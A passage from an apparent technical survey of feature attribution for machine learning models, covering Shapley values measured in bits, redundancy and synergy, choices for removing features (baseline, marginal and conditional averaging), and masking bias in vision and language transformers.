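A negative score means the response would have been more likely, on average, with another token in that position. Shilpika and colleagues found a useful case in a small Llama model. The prompt began with the label "Passage:", gave a fact about the Cassini space probe, and asked when it was launched. The response was muddled, and the fragment "age" in "Passage" had a negative score. The model's probabilities favored the ending of "Sentence" instead. When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence:", the model answered clearly that the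 year was 1997, and the nonsense word "Passentence" also worked.

Shilpika and colleagues also calculated the entropy of each position, a measure of how freely the token could vary given the rest of the prompt. A token with a score near zero usually had low entropy, meaning that the context already implied it. In the older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, many tokens had scores near zero but high entropy, so they were neither predictable nor useful. The researchers interpret this as a sign of incomplete training. This is plausible but untested, since they compared eight different models on seven prompts and didn't follow any model through its training. All eight were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

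The method has no settings to tune, but it takes a lot of computation because every score requires a pass through the whole vocabulary. The scores also depend on how the model splits words. Labels such as "Sentence" got high scores when they were a single token and lower ones when they were split in two, probably because half a word is easy to guess from the other half.

### The missing axioms

None of these methods satisfies all four of Shapley's axioms. The table shows which ones hold, assuming that each method finds its best solution:

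| Method | Completeness | Symmetry | Null feature | Linearity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2X and INVASE | No | No | No | No |
| REAL-X | No | No | Yes | No |
| IBA | No | No | For activations only | No |
| PMI of a patch or token | No | Yes | Yes | For log-probabilities only |

L2X violates symmetry when two features are copies of each other and k is 1, because it can select only one. It violates the null-feature axiom if k is larger than the number of features that matter, and both L2X and INVASE violate it if they select an irrelevant feature to encode the prediction. The penalty in REAL-X and IBA removes anything useless, but an IBA map can still give a score to an irrelevant pixel next to a relevant one. PMI is linear in log-probabilities but not in probabilities, so averaging two networks' probabilities does not average their scores. IBA also violates implementation invariance,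 because it depends on a hidden layer that can differ between networks with identical outputs.

The lack of completeness matters little for L2X and REAL-X, because they identify which features are enough and don't assign shares that need to add up. It matters more for maps in bits, because readers will naturally take the bits as portions of a total. In the example with "same" and "different", each feature has a PMI of 1 bit once the other is known, which suggests 2 bits in all, but the two features together provide only 1.

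Revealing the features one at a time would give the correct total, but the first feature revealed would get 0 bits and the second would get 1, regardless of the order. Averaging over both orders gives each feature half a bit, which is its Shapley value in a game whose payoff is information.

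## Shapley values counted in bits

The Shapley axioms specify how to divide a payoff but not what the payoff should be. One option from information theory is the number of bits that a coalition's features provide about the label. The Shapley formula then divides those bits among the features.

Suppose two witnesses watch the toss of a fair coin. Each is right nine times in ten, and their mistakes are independent. The features are the two reports, and the label Y is the side that came up. Either report alone provides 0.53 bits about Y. Both together provide 0.74 bits, so the second report adds only 0.21. Each report comes first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is (0.53 + 0.21)/2 = 0.37 bits.

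### From loss to information

Analysts usually record a network's loss, which is a penalty for poor predictions, rather than bits. For classifiers the usual choice is log loss, −log₂ q(y), where q(y) is the probability the network gave to the correct label y. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues prove that payoffs based on log loss are amounts of information under two assumptions:

- The network is optimal, meaning that its outputs are the true probabilities p(Y | x).
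- Removal is conditional, meaning that the output for a coalition S is the network's average output over inputs that share the known features x_S.

Together, these assumptions make the output for S equal to p(Y | x_S), the best possible prediction from those features. If the payoff is minus the loss on one example, the gain over the empty coalition is

v(S) − v(∅) = log₂ p(y | x_S) − log₂ p(y) = log₂ [p(y | x_S) / p(y)]

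This is the pointwise mutual information between the known features and the correct label. Its average over all examples is the mutual information I(Y; X_S). Other payoffs have similar counterparts, up to a constant that cancels out of every marginal contribution:

| Payoff of S | Information quantity | Methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minus the loss on one example | Pointwise mutual information with the correct label | LossSHAP |
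| Minus the loss on one input, averaged over the labels it could have | Minus the KL divergence of p(Y given x_S) from p(Y given x) | INVASE |
| Minus the loss over a dataset | Mutual information with the label | SAGE, permutation tests |
| Minus the loss on one input, with the full output in place of the label | Minus the KL divergence between the full and partial outputs | L2X, REAL-X |
| Minus the loss over a dataset, with the full output in place of the label | Mutual information with the output | Shapley Effects |

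These payoffs can give different scores for the same input. Suppose the coin lands heads, the first witness says "heads" and the second says "tails". The reports cancel out, so an optimal network gives heads a probability of 0.5, as it would with no reports.

If the payoff uses the true label, the first report raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9 when it comes before the misleading report, and from 0.1 to 0.5 when it comes after. These gains are 0.85 and 2.32 bits, so its Shapley value is their average, 1.58 bits, and the misleading report gets −1.58. If the payoff is the distance from the full output, both reports get zero, because either report alone moves the prediction 0.74 bits away from the final answer and adding the other brings it back. The true-label payoff is better for identifying the misleading report, and the distance payoff is better for explaining why the network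 ended up undecided.

### Networks that are not optimal

The last two rows of the table apply even to real networks, which are not optimal. Let Z be a label drawn at random from the network's own output probabilities. Conditional removal then makes the output for S exactly p(Z | x_S), however poor the network is. The payoffs therefore measure information about the network's answer rather than the true label.

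Payoffs that use the true label do depend on calibration. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) splits the average log loss into two parts: the uncertainty that even an optimal model would have, and the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the network's. The second part lowers the payoff of a badly calibrated network.

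For example, suppose there is only one witness and a network always gives a probability of 0.99 to the side the witness names. The report still carries 0.53 bits about the coin, but the payoff based on the network's loss is only 0.32 bits. The report carries 0.92 bits about the network's own answer. Comparing 0.32 with 0.92 shows that the network relies on the report more than it should. If the network's confidence rose to 0.9999, the loss-based payoff would be −0.33 bits, even though mutual information is never negative.

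### SAGE

SAGE, the global method from the first section, uses the dataset payoff. Under the two assumptions, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × I(Y; Xᵢ | X_S)

The conditional mutual information I(Y; Xᵢ | X_S) is the number of bits that Xᵢ adds about Y once X_S is known. Shapley values built from these terms are never negative and sum to I(Y; X), the total information the features carry about Y. They also don't depend on a feature's units or scale, so a gene gets the same score whether the data list its count or the logarithm of its count. For models that predict a number and use squared error, the same argument gives shares of explained variance instead of bits.

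The published algorithm fills in missing features while ignoring their correlation with the known ones, so it only approximates these quantities. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that the scores therefore reflect the information in each feature less and the model's mechanism more.

To test whether the scores represent predictive power, they drew several thousand subsets of features for each of five datasets and trained a new model on each subset. They then correlated the new model's performance with the sum of the subset's scores:

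| Method | Bank marketing | Bike rental | Credit | Cancer genes | Digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAGE | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Permutation test (shuffle one feature) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Single-feature models | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Ablation (retrain without one feature) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.26 | −0.04 | −0.45 |

Ablation fails on the larger datasets because the other features can make up for the loss of almost any one. The results give little reason to prefer SAGE to the much simpler permutation test. But in a second test, SAGE was the most effective method for choosing a small set of pixels from which a new model could recognize digits. It can also help with debugging. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in a copy of the bank data, the month's score fell sharply.

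### Entropy games

A prediction has a degree of uncertainty as well as a value, and ordinary Shapley values explain only the value. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) give a simple example. X and Z are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome is

Y ~ N(X, Z²)

The expected value of Y is X, so X gets all the credit and Z gets none. But Z determines how far Y is likely to be from X, which matters to anyone acting on the prediction.

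Watson and colleagues therefore study payoffs based on entropy and KL divergence. To compare three of them, take a model with one feature, which equals 1 in 80% of cases. The label is "yes" with probability 0.75 when the feature is 1 and 0.5 when it is 0, so 70% of labels are "yes" overall. The last column gives the feature's score when its value is 0:

| Payoff of S | What the scores sum to | Score in bits |
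| --- | --- | --- |
| Minus the KL divergence of p(Y given x_S) from p(Y given x) | KL divergence of p(Y) from p(Y given x) | 0.13 |
| Minus the entropy of Y given x_S | Entropy of Y before seeing x, minus its entropy after | −0.12 |
| Average entropy of full predictions for inputs that share x_S | Entropy of this prediction, minus the average entropy of all predictions | 0.15 |

The value 0 moves the probability of "yes" from 0.7 to 0.5, so it is informative and its score under the KL payoff is positive. It also makes the label harder to predict, so its score under the second payoff is negative. The third payoff shows that this prediction is 0.15 bits less certain than the average prediction.

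In the example with Y ~ N(X, Z²), the third payoff gives X a score of zero and Z a score of log₂ Z + 1.44. Z's score is −1.88 bits when Z = 0.1, because the prediction is unusually certain, and 1.29 bits when Z = 0.9.

The third payoff is suited to explaining why the model is less certain about some inputs than others. It doesn't measure how much information a feature provides. If the features determine the label exactly, every full prediction has zero entropy, so every score is zero.

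Watson and colleagues prove that, with the first two payoffs, a feature's marginal contribution to S is zero for every possible input if and only if the feature is independent of Y given X_S. With ordinary payoffs, this independence also implies a zero contribution, but the reverse is not true, as Z shows.

For a single input, a zero contribution can still be a coincidence. Suppose X and Z are fair bits and Y is 1 with probability 0.3 + 0.4X − 0.2Z. When both bits are 1, learning X first raises the probability that Y is 1 from 0.4 to 0.6. The full input gives a probability of 0.5, which is equally far from both, so learning X doesn't change the KL payoff. Exact coincidences are extremely rare, but near misses may be common in finite samples. The theorem also applies to marginal contributions. A Shapley value averages many of them, which Watson and colleagues concede makes the result harder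 to interpret.

Watson and colleagues use the third payoff in all their experiments. They trained networks to distinguish similar handwritten digits and estimated the uncertainty by running each network with random units switched off. The upper loop of a 9 reduced the network's uncertainty, while an oddly angled 8 with a small lower loop increased it. For movie reviews, uncertainty came from passages such as one that said a film was not great cinema but was entertaining. These results are plausible, but they had to be judged by eye.

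The experiments with known answers are stronger evidence. In one simulation, five features determined the average outcome and five others determined its variance, and the scores separated the two groups. For a typical feature that affected the average, 90% of its scores for the average lay between −4.59 and 4.13, and 90% of its scores for the variance lay between −0.05 and 0.13. For a typical feature that affected only the variance, those ranges were −0.09 to 0.10 and −0.48 to 1.03. When the researchers deleted half the data, a feature that mattered for the variance still outranked one that didn't 68% of the time, against 50% by chance. They also added a little noise to one feature in each of four real test sets, and that feature received large scores for uncertainty.

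### Half a bit each

Measuring Shapley values in bits gives them a clear unit but doesn't show how the features work together. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. This is the "same" or "different" example from the previous section, where each feature has a Shapley value of half a bit.

Now let X₁ be a fair bit, X₂ an exact copy of it, and Y equal to both. Whichever feature joins first provides the whole bit, and the other adds nothing, so each again has a Shapley value of half a bit.

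The two cases are opposites. The exclusive-or is pure synergy, since the information exists only in the combination. The copies are pure redundancy, since either feature could replace the other. Someone who wants to save money by no longer measuring X₂ would lose everything in the first case and nothing in the second, but the scores are identical. For two features, the reason is clear from the formula:

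φ₁ = ½ [I(Y; X₁) + I(Y; X₁ | X₂)]

The two terms are 0 and 1 for the exclusive-or, and 1 and 0 for the copies. The average is the same.

This also makes the scores risky for choosing features. Suppose Y has two independent parts. Two identical features each provide 1 bit about the first part, and a third feature provides 0.4 bits about the second. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. An analyst who keeps the top two features gets 1 bit, but keeping one of the identical features and the third would provide 1.4 bits. Sarpong and Commey warn against using global Shapley scores as a selection criterion, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen.

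### Selection as a search for excess

Methods that select features directly, such as L2X, can separate the two cases. Covert and colleagues connect these methods to game theory through a quantity called excess. If zᵢ is the payment proposed for player i, the excess of a coalition is

e(S, z) = v(S) − Σ zᵢ, summed over the members of S

A coalition with positive excess could earn more alone than its members would receive. In economics, such a coalition is likely to break away. Features can't break away, but a large excess is still a sign of a valuable group.

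L2X amounts to allocating zero to every feature and finding the coalition of k features with the highest excess. INVASE and REAL-X amount to allocating the same λ to every feature, so the excess of a coalition S is v(S) − λ|S|, its payoff minus the penalty on the number of features. The methods are designed to find the coalition with the highest excess, but a selector that encodes the label in its choices, as in the previous section, can miss it.

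With λ = 0.3 bits, the pair has the highest excess in the exclusive-or, at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 bits. A single feature has an excess of −0.3. For the copies, a single feature has the highest excess, at 0.7 bits, because the second would add no information and lower the excess by 0.3.

Other methods look for a small set of features to delete. Meaningful Perturbations, a method for images, minimizes the excess of the features that remain. Its answers are the reverse:

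| | Exclusive-or | Copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Best set to keep | Both | Either one |
| Best set to delete | Either one | Both |

Selection therefore recovers a distinction that the Shapley values lose. But it gives the unselected copy no score, so a user who sees only one copy in the explanation may wrongly conclude that the other is uninformative.

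### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, gives redundancy and synergy separate numbers. For two features it has four terms:

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = r + u₁ + u₂ + s

Here r is redundant information, available from either feature, and s is synergistic information, available only from both together. The terms u₁ and u₂ are unique to one feature. Alone, X₁ provides r + u₁. Added to X₂, it provides u₁ + s. Substituting these into the formula for the Shapley value gives

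φ₁ = u₁ + (r + s)/2

The Shapley value is therefore the feature's unique information plus half the redundancy and half the synergy. An older measure, co-information, equals r − s, as *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains. It is 1 for the copies, −1 for the exclusive-or, and 0 for any system with equal redundancy and synergy.

Mutual information provides only three equations for the four terms, one for each feature and one for the pair, so one term needs a separate definition. A common choice, which *Information encryption in the expert management of strategic uncertainty* (2016) uses, is to define redundancy as the minimum information. For each value of Y, the analyst calculates how much each feature reveals about that value, takes the smaller amount, and averages the results. The other three terms follow by subtraction. This gives r =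 1 for the copies and s = 1 for the exclusive-or, with every other term zero.

The definition works less well in other cases. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits and let Y be the pair (X₁, X₂). Intuitively, each feature provides one unique bit. But each reveals 1 bit about every value of Y, so the minimum is 1 bit, and the decomposition assigns 1 bit to redundancy and 1 bit to synergy. The definition compares only how much information the features provide, not whether it is the same information.

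No method that uses only the coalition payoffs can solve this problem. Take three independent fair bits A, B and C. Let X₁ be the pair (A, B), let X₂ be (A, C), and let Y consist of A and the exclusive-or of B and C. Here A is redundant and the exclusive-or is synergistic. Each feature alone provides 1 bit about Y, and together they provide 2, as in the previous case. Shapley values, excess and co-information depend only on those payoffs, so they are the same in both cases.

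Some other definitions of redundancy use the information that the features have in common. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) shows that such definitions can't guarantee non-negative terms when the features are independent and any redundancy comes from how Y depends on them. In *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory*, Ay, Polani and Virgo (2019) avoid the dispute over how to define redundancy by using game theory to give each combination of features a fair share of the information. Their decomposition has terms for unique and synergistic information but none for redundancy, so it isn't suited to finding features that could replace each other.

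### A score for unique information

A user may want to know only how much a feature provides that similar features don't. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, proposed a score for this purpose. For each feature, their method chooses a small set K of strongly related features, called its neighborhood, and calculates

MCIRᵢ = 2U / (U + J)

where U = I(Z; Xᵢ | X_K) is the information that feature i adds to its neighbors, and J = I(Z; Xᵢ, X_K) is the information in the whole group. Z is the model's output, so the score describes the model rather than the true label. It ranges from 0, when the feature adds nothing to its neighbors, to 1, when the neighbors alone are uninformative.

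For the copied bits, each feature is the other's neighbor, so U = 0 and both score zero. This correctly shows that either one can be removed if the other is kept, but a user who deleted every feature that scored zero would lose all the information. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that statistics alone can't show which of two copies is the original.

The same thing happens gradually as features become more alike. In one of the paper's examples, the output depends on X₁, another feature and noise, while X₂ is an imperfect copy of X₁ with no influence on the output. Given X₁, X₂ always scores zero, as intended. But the score of X₁ given X₂ falls from 0.45 to 0.07 as their correlation rises from 0.9 to 0.99, even though the output depends on X₁ just as much in both cases.

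For the exclusive-or, the score depends on the choice of neighbors. If the analyst makes X₁ and X₂ neighbors, U and J are both 1 bit and each feature gets the maximum score of 1. But the method looks for neighbors among correlated features, and these two are independent. Without neighbors, U, J and the score are all zero. The name "unique information" is slightly misleading because U equals u₁ + s, so it includes synergy. Sengupta and colleagues state that MCIR is not a full partial information decomposition and doesn't isolate synergy.

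The experiments support a limited use for MCIR. It had its clearest advantage on data with deliberately added near-copies, while comparisons with SHAP and SAGE on real data gave mixed results. The automatic procedure for choosing the neighborhood's size selected a single neighbor in every test run, across 48 combinations of sample size and settings. One neighbor is enough to detect a copy, but not to detect that a column of totals is redundant because it is the sum of two other columns.

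## What it means to remove a feature

A network trained on ten inputs needs ten numbers to compute anything. To calculate a payoff for a coalition of three features, an analyst therefore has to decide what to give the network in place of the other seven. The Shapley axioms don't determine this choice, because they apply only after the analyst has fixed the payoffs.

At minimum, Covert and colleagues require that a coalition's payoff depend only on the features in it. Blurring fails this test because a large object such as a mountain remains visible. LIME's procedure for tabular data also fails, because it replaces a removed category with a different one, so the replacement still depends on the original value. Many other removal rules pass, but they give different results.

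### Three ways to fill the gap

Let x_S be the known values and R the set of removed features. The three most common definitions are:

- Fixed baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R). The removed features take their values from a reference input x′, such as a black image.
- Marginal averaging: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. The removed features take their values from a random training example, whatever the known values are, and the payoff is the average output over many such examples.
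- Conditional averaging: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]. The average covers only examples that share the known values.

Marginal averaging ignores any dependence between known and removed features. It preserves correlations among the removed features, because their values all come from the same example. If the features are independent, marginal and conditional averaging give the same payoffs.

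A small model shows how they can differ. Let f(x) = x₁, and let x₂ be an exact copy of x₁ that the model does not use. Both features average 0 over the data, and the input is (1, 1).

| Known features | Baseline (0, 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |

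The columns differ only when x₂ alone is known. Under conditional averaging, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the expected output is 1. Under marginal averaging, x₁ still varies independently of x₂, so the expected output is 0.

All three columns satisfy the null-feature axiom, even though the last one gives half the credit to x₂, which the model never uses. The axiom applies to the payoff function v, and x₂ changes the conditional payoff when it joins first. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, emphasize this difference between v and the model f, which people want to understand. Conditional averaging is linear if the list of features stays the same, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Their example in which it violates linearity changes the list, since they score each of two models using only the feature it refers to, and then score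 the sum of the models using both features.

The scores do depend on which features are listed, however. If the table had nine unused copies of x₁ instead of one, the conditional score of x₁ would fall from 1/2 to 1/10. Chen and colleagues saw a milder effect when they added body mass index, which their mortality model did not use, to the explanation. The scores of the four features that the model did use became relatively smaller.

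### The case for conditional averaging

One argument for conditional averaging comes from probability theory. If f(x) estimates the probability of a label given all the features, it is natural to treat v(S) as an estimate of the probability given only the known ones. The two are then related by

p(y | x_S) = Σ p(x_R | x_S) p(y | x_S, x_R)

where the sum runs over all possible values of the removed features. Covert and colleagues prove that, for any given distribution of inputs, only one way of extending f to coalitions obeys the laws of probability, and it is conditional averaging under that distribution. The same holds for models that predict an expected value. A fixed baseline is consistent only with an imaginary world in which every input equals the baseline. Marginal averaging is consistent with the real data only if the features are independent.

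The proposition guarantees consistency but not accuracy, since averaging a network's wrong outputs gives another wrong output. It also assumes that a partial output should be a prediction from partial knowledge, which defenders of marginal averaging don't accept.

The other main argument is that baselines and marginal averaging produce inputs that could never occur. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of census data, where marginal averaging can combine the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband". Nothing in training determined how the network should handle such an input. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to predict "dog" when an image contains many random black pixels. The explanation of a real dog photograph could then depend heavily on how the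 classifier reacts to the black pixels.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of such inputs on a problem with a known answer. Each artificial example had 20 features. In ordinary examples, all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five features the five highest scores. Marginal averaging failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional averaging made far fewer errors. Marginal averaging did worse because combining half of one ordinary example with half of another often creates an outlier.

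Marginal scores can also differ between models that give the same outputs on real data. In the copied-feature example, x₁ always equals x₂, so the functions x₁, x₂ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ give the same output for every input in the data. At (1, 1), their marginal scores are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (11, −10), while the conditional scores are (1/2, 1/2) for all three.

Someone could exploit marginal scores to hide a bias. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the sex field changed. The new network agreed with the original on 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate. Its marginal score for sex was zero, but its conditional scores were similar to the original's.

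### The case for marginal averaging

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that conditional averaging is the wrong way to measure a feature's relevance to an algorithm. They distinguish the features of a person or object in the world from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Even if x₁ and x₂ are inseparable in the world, anyone can change the input x₂ and leave x₁ alone. If the output never changes when they do this, x₂ is irrelevant to the algorithm.

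They express this with the do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced to distinguish setting a variable from observing it. Observing x₂ = 1 is evidence about x₁, but setting x₂ to 1 is not. When an analyst sets the inputs in S and lets the others vary as usual, the expected output is

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

which is marginal averaging. The formula requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world, because the inputs certainly cause the output. Janzing and colleagues therefore regard SHAP's conditional definition as mistaken, and the marginal averages that Lundberg and Lee used to approximate it as correct. They wanted to discourage others from "improving" SHAP with better conditional estimates.

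Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrated the problem with data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional averaging also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They pointed out that such scores could lead a fairness reviewer to conclude that a model uses a feature it ignores.

The same distinction affects how to interpret the census experiment. The marginal score of zero is correct for the sex field, because editing that field no longer changes the output. But a field such as "relationship = husband" reveals a person's sex, so the network can still treat men and women differently. Conditional scores can detect this where marginal scores may miss it, but they can't show whether the network uses "husband" as a substitute for sex or for some legitimate reason. An auditor would need to know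 both which fields the network uses and what its outputs reveal about a person's sex.

### The model or the data

Chen and colleagues call marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data". Frye and colleagues found further evidence for the second description. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten yes-or-no questions about drug use, and calculated Shapley values from the models' actual accuracy. The results matched the conditional scores of a single model trained on all ten questions. The conditional scores therefore showed which answers were predictive, which is what a scientist studying drug use would want to know.

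The phrase "true to the model" fits deep networks less well than linear models. A linear model follows the same rule everywhere, so unrealistic inputs cause no problems. A deep network may behave erratically on them. Marginal scores still describe the network, but they combine its behavior on these inputs, which will never arise in use, with the behavior that users will encounter.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which applies the do-operator to the features in the world instead of to the numbers entered into the algorithm. If x₁ and x₂ are copies because they share a cause, changing x₂ does not change x₁, and the scores are (1, 0). If x₂ causes x₁, changing x₂ also changes x₁, and the scores are (1/2, 1/2). The analyst has to know which case applies, because the data look the same in both.

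Researchers haven't agreed on what removing a feature means. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form standard, and *shapr* (2025), an article on software for calculating it, warns that marginal scores can mislead when features depend strongly on one another. But Covert and colleagues note that the SHAP software uses marginal averaging by default. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as "a source of controversy". Readers therefore can't tell exactly what "SHAP values" mean in a study that doesn't name its removal rule.

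### Many Shapley values for one prediction

Sundararajan and Najmi list methods that all use the Shapley value but give different answers. Some retrain the model for every subset of features. Others average over the training data, over a uniform distribution, over each feature separately, or over a distribution implied by a decision tree. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless as a reason for choosing any one of them.

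The differences can be large even for a simple function. Take f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂, where x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and x₂ is a copy of it. At the input (1, 1), four of the rules give:

| Values for the removed features | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| All from one random example | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Each from a separate random example | 0.875 | 0.375 | 1.25 |
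| From examples that match the known features | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Even the sums disagree, because each rule implies its own reference output.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline, and they prove a uniqueness result whose axioms apply to the model itself. Besides the usual conditions, they require that the scores not depend on a feature's units, and that if the output never falls as a feature rises, that feature's score not fall either. The analyst must still choose the baseline, which they consider an advantage. To explain a refused loan, for instance, the analyst can give the baseline the applicant's age, so that age scores zero and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. If no baseline stands out, they suggest averaging over random ones, which is marginal averaging.

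### Estimating conditional averages

Conditional averaging is much harder to compute than the alternatives. The obvious approach is to average over training examples that share the known values, but there may be none. If every value in the input is unique, adding the first feature leaves only the input itself, so that feature gets all the credit. Each feature is added first equally often, so all of them get the same score, regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would be enough to cause this. Sundararajan and Najmi tried accepting approximate matches, but the scores then depended on how close a match had to be.

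For deep networks, researchers use three main alternatives. The first is a generative model that fills in the missing features with plausible values, like the replacement image patches Yi and colleagues used. Frye and colleagues trained one network to compress complete examples into a few numbers and reconstruct them, and another to guess those numbers from the known features alone. They could then generate many complete inputs, run the network being explained on each, and average the outputs.

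The second alternative is a surrogate model, a separate network g that learns to predict the original network's output from partial inputs. As in REAL-X, training hides a random set of features from each example. It replaces them with a value that never occurs in the data, such as −1, and minimizes

E[(f(x) − g(x_S))²]

This works because the conditional average is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes. In the copied-feature example, a surrogate given only x₂ = 1 learns to output 1.

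Frye and colleagues compared the squared errors of the two approaches on four datasets:

| Dataset | Marginal averaging | Generative model | Surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone (shellfish) age | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

No method can reach zero error, because partial inputs don't fully determine the output. For drug use, where exact matches were available, the lowest possible error was 0.0436, so the surrogate was close to the best possible result. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative approach. However, every network needs its own surrogate, while one generative model can serve all networks trained on the same data. Defenders of marginal averaging don't want it to predict the output from partial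 knowledge, so its poor results don't count against it.

The third alternative is to hide random features while training the original network, so that it learns to treat the replacement value as "unknown". Covert and colleagues prove that an ideal network trained this way returns exactly the conditional average. This avoids the need for a second model, but the developer has to plan for it in advance. Retraining an existing network this way changes it, so the explanation describes the new network rather than the original.

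### Whether a mask represents absence

Many analysts still mask features with black, gray or blurred pixels. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, proposed a test for such masks. They describe a network's output as a sum of effects, each of which appears only when all the features in a particular group are present. These effects are the weights on the unanimity games from the second section. If a bird's forehead, eyes and beak jointly raise the score, masking the forehead should remove their joint effect. A blurred forehead may leave part of it in place, and three black patches in a row may create a new effect by looking like a line.

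A small function shows what a bad baseline can do. Suppose

f(x) = (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3)

and the input is (3, 4), so the output is 1. At a baseline of (2, 3), both factors are zero and the features get 1/2 each. At a baseline of (1, 1), the output is 2, and the scores are −1 and 0. The second attribution is complete and follows all the axioms, but it turns one joint effect into a mixture of separate and joint ones.

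Ren and colleagues measured how much of the original effects remained after masking, together with any new ones. Lower ratios are better:

| Mask | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average pixel | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional average | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Zeros are the worst choice for digits and average pixels are the worst for photographs, so a mask that suits one network may not suit another. The learned baseline's success is less informative because Ren and colleagues define the best baseline as the one that leaves the fewest and weakest effects, which is close to what the ratio measures. They assume that the simplest description of a network is the true one, but this could be false for some networks.

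### Masking in transformers

Convolutional networks slide filters across the whole image, so they need a value at every pixel. A vision transformer treats each patch as a token, so an analyst can leave some patches out. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) compared dropping patches from a transformer's input with blacking them out for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. With a quarter of the image blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were already mostly unrelated to the picture. With half blacked out, it tended to predict "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. The transformer usually kept its original prediction or changed to a related one.

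The black squares also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different mask colors and compared the features it ranked highest. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed with one another hardly more than random ones would. For the transformer, they were necessarily identical because dropping a token involves no color. Retraining with half the patches removed made ResNet-50 much less sensitive to masking but made little difference to the transformer. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows more images that transformers classify correctly after discarding tokens but ResNet-50 misclassifies after masking.

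Dropping a token removes its content completely, so it meets Covert and colleagues' minimum requirement. But the resulting prediction isn't guaranteed to be a conditional average, because a transformer trained only on complete images never learned what to predict from partial ones.

Transformers can also fail badly if analysts mask them in the traditional way. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to detect brain tumors. Blacking out irrelevant parts of a scan changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. They corrected such errors without changing the network. Their method, MCal, takes the raw class scores z that the network gives a masked input and replaces them with

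Wz + b

where the matrix W and vector b are chosen to recover the network's answer to the complete input as often as possible. For two classes, this means learning only six numbers. MCal is in effect a tiny surrogate model that sees the network's output in place of the masked input. It therefore can't separate two masked scans that produce the same scores, even if only one shows a tumor.

Sridhar and colleagues measured bias as the KL divergence between the classes predicted for masked and complete inputs. MCal often did better than retraining the network or using attention masks, which tell a transformer to ignore certain tokens. Retraining reduced the bias to 0.0007 for the brain scans. But for the language model Llama 3.1, where the mask was a made-up word, retraining left a bias of 0.17 and 0.15 on two sets of medical questions.

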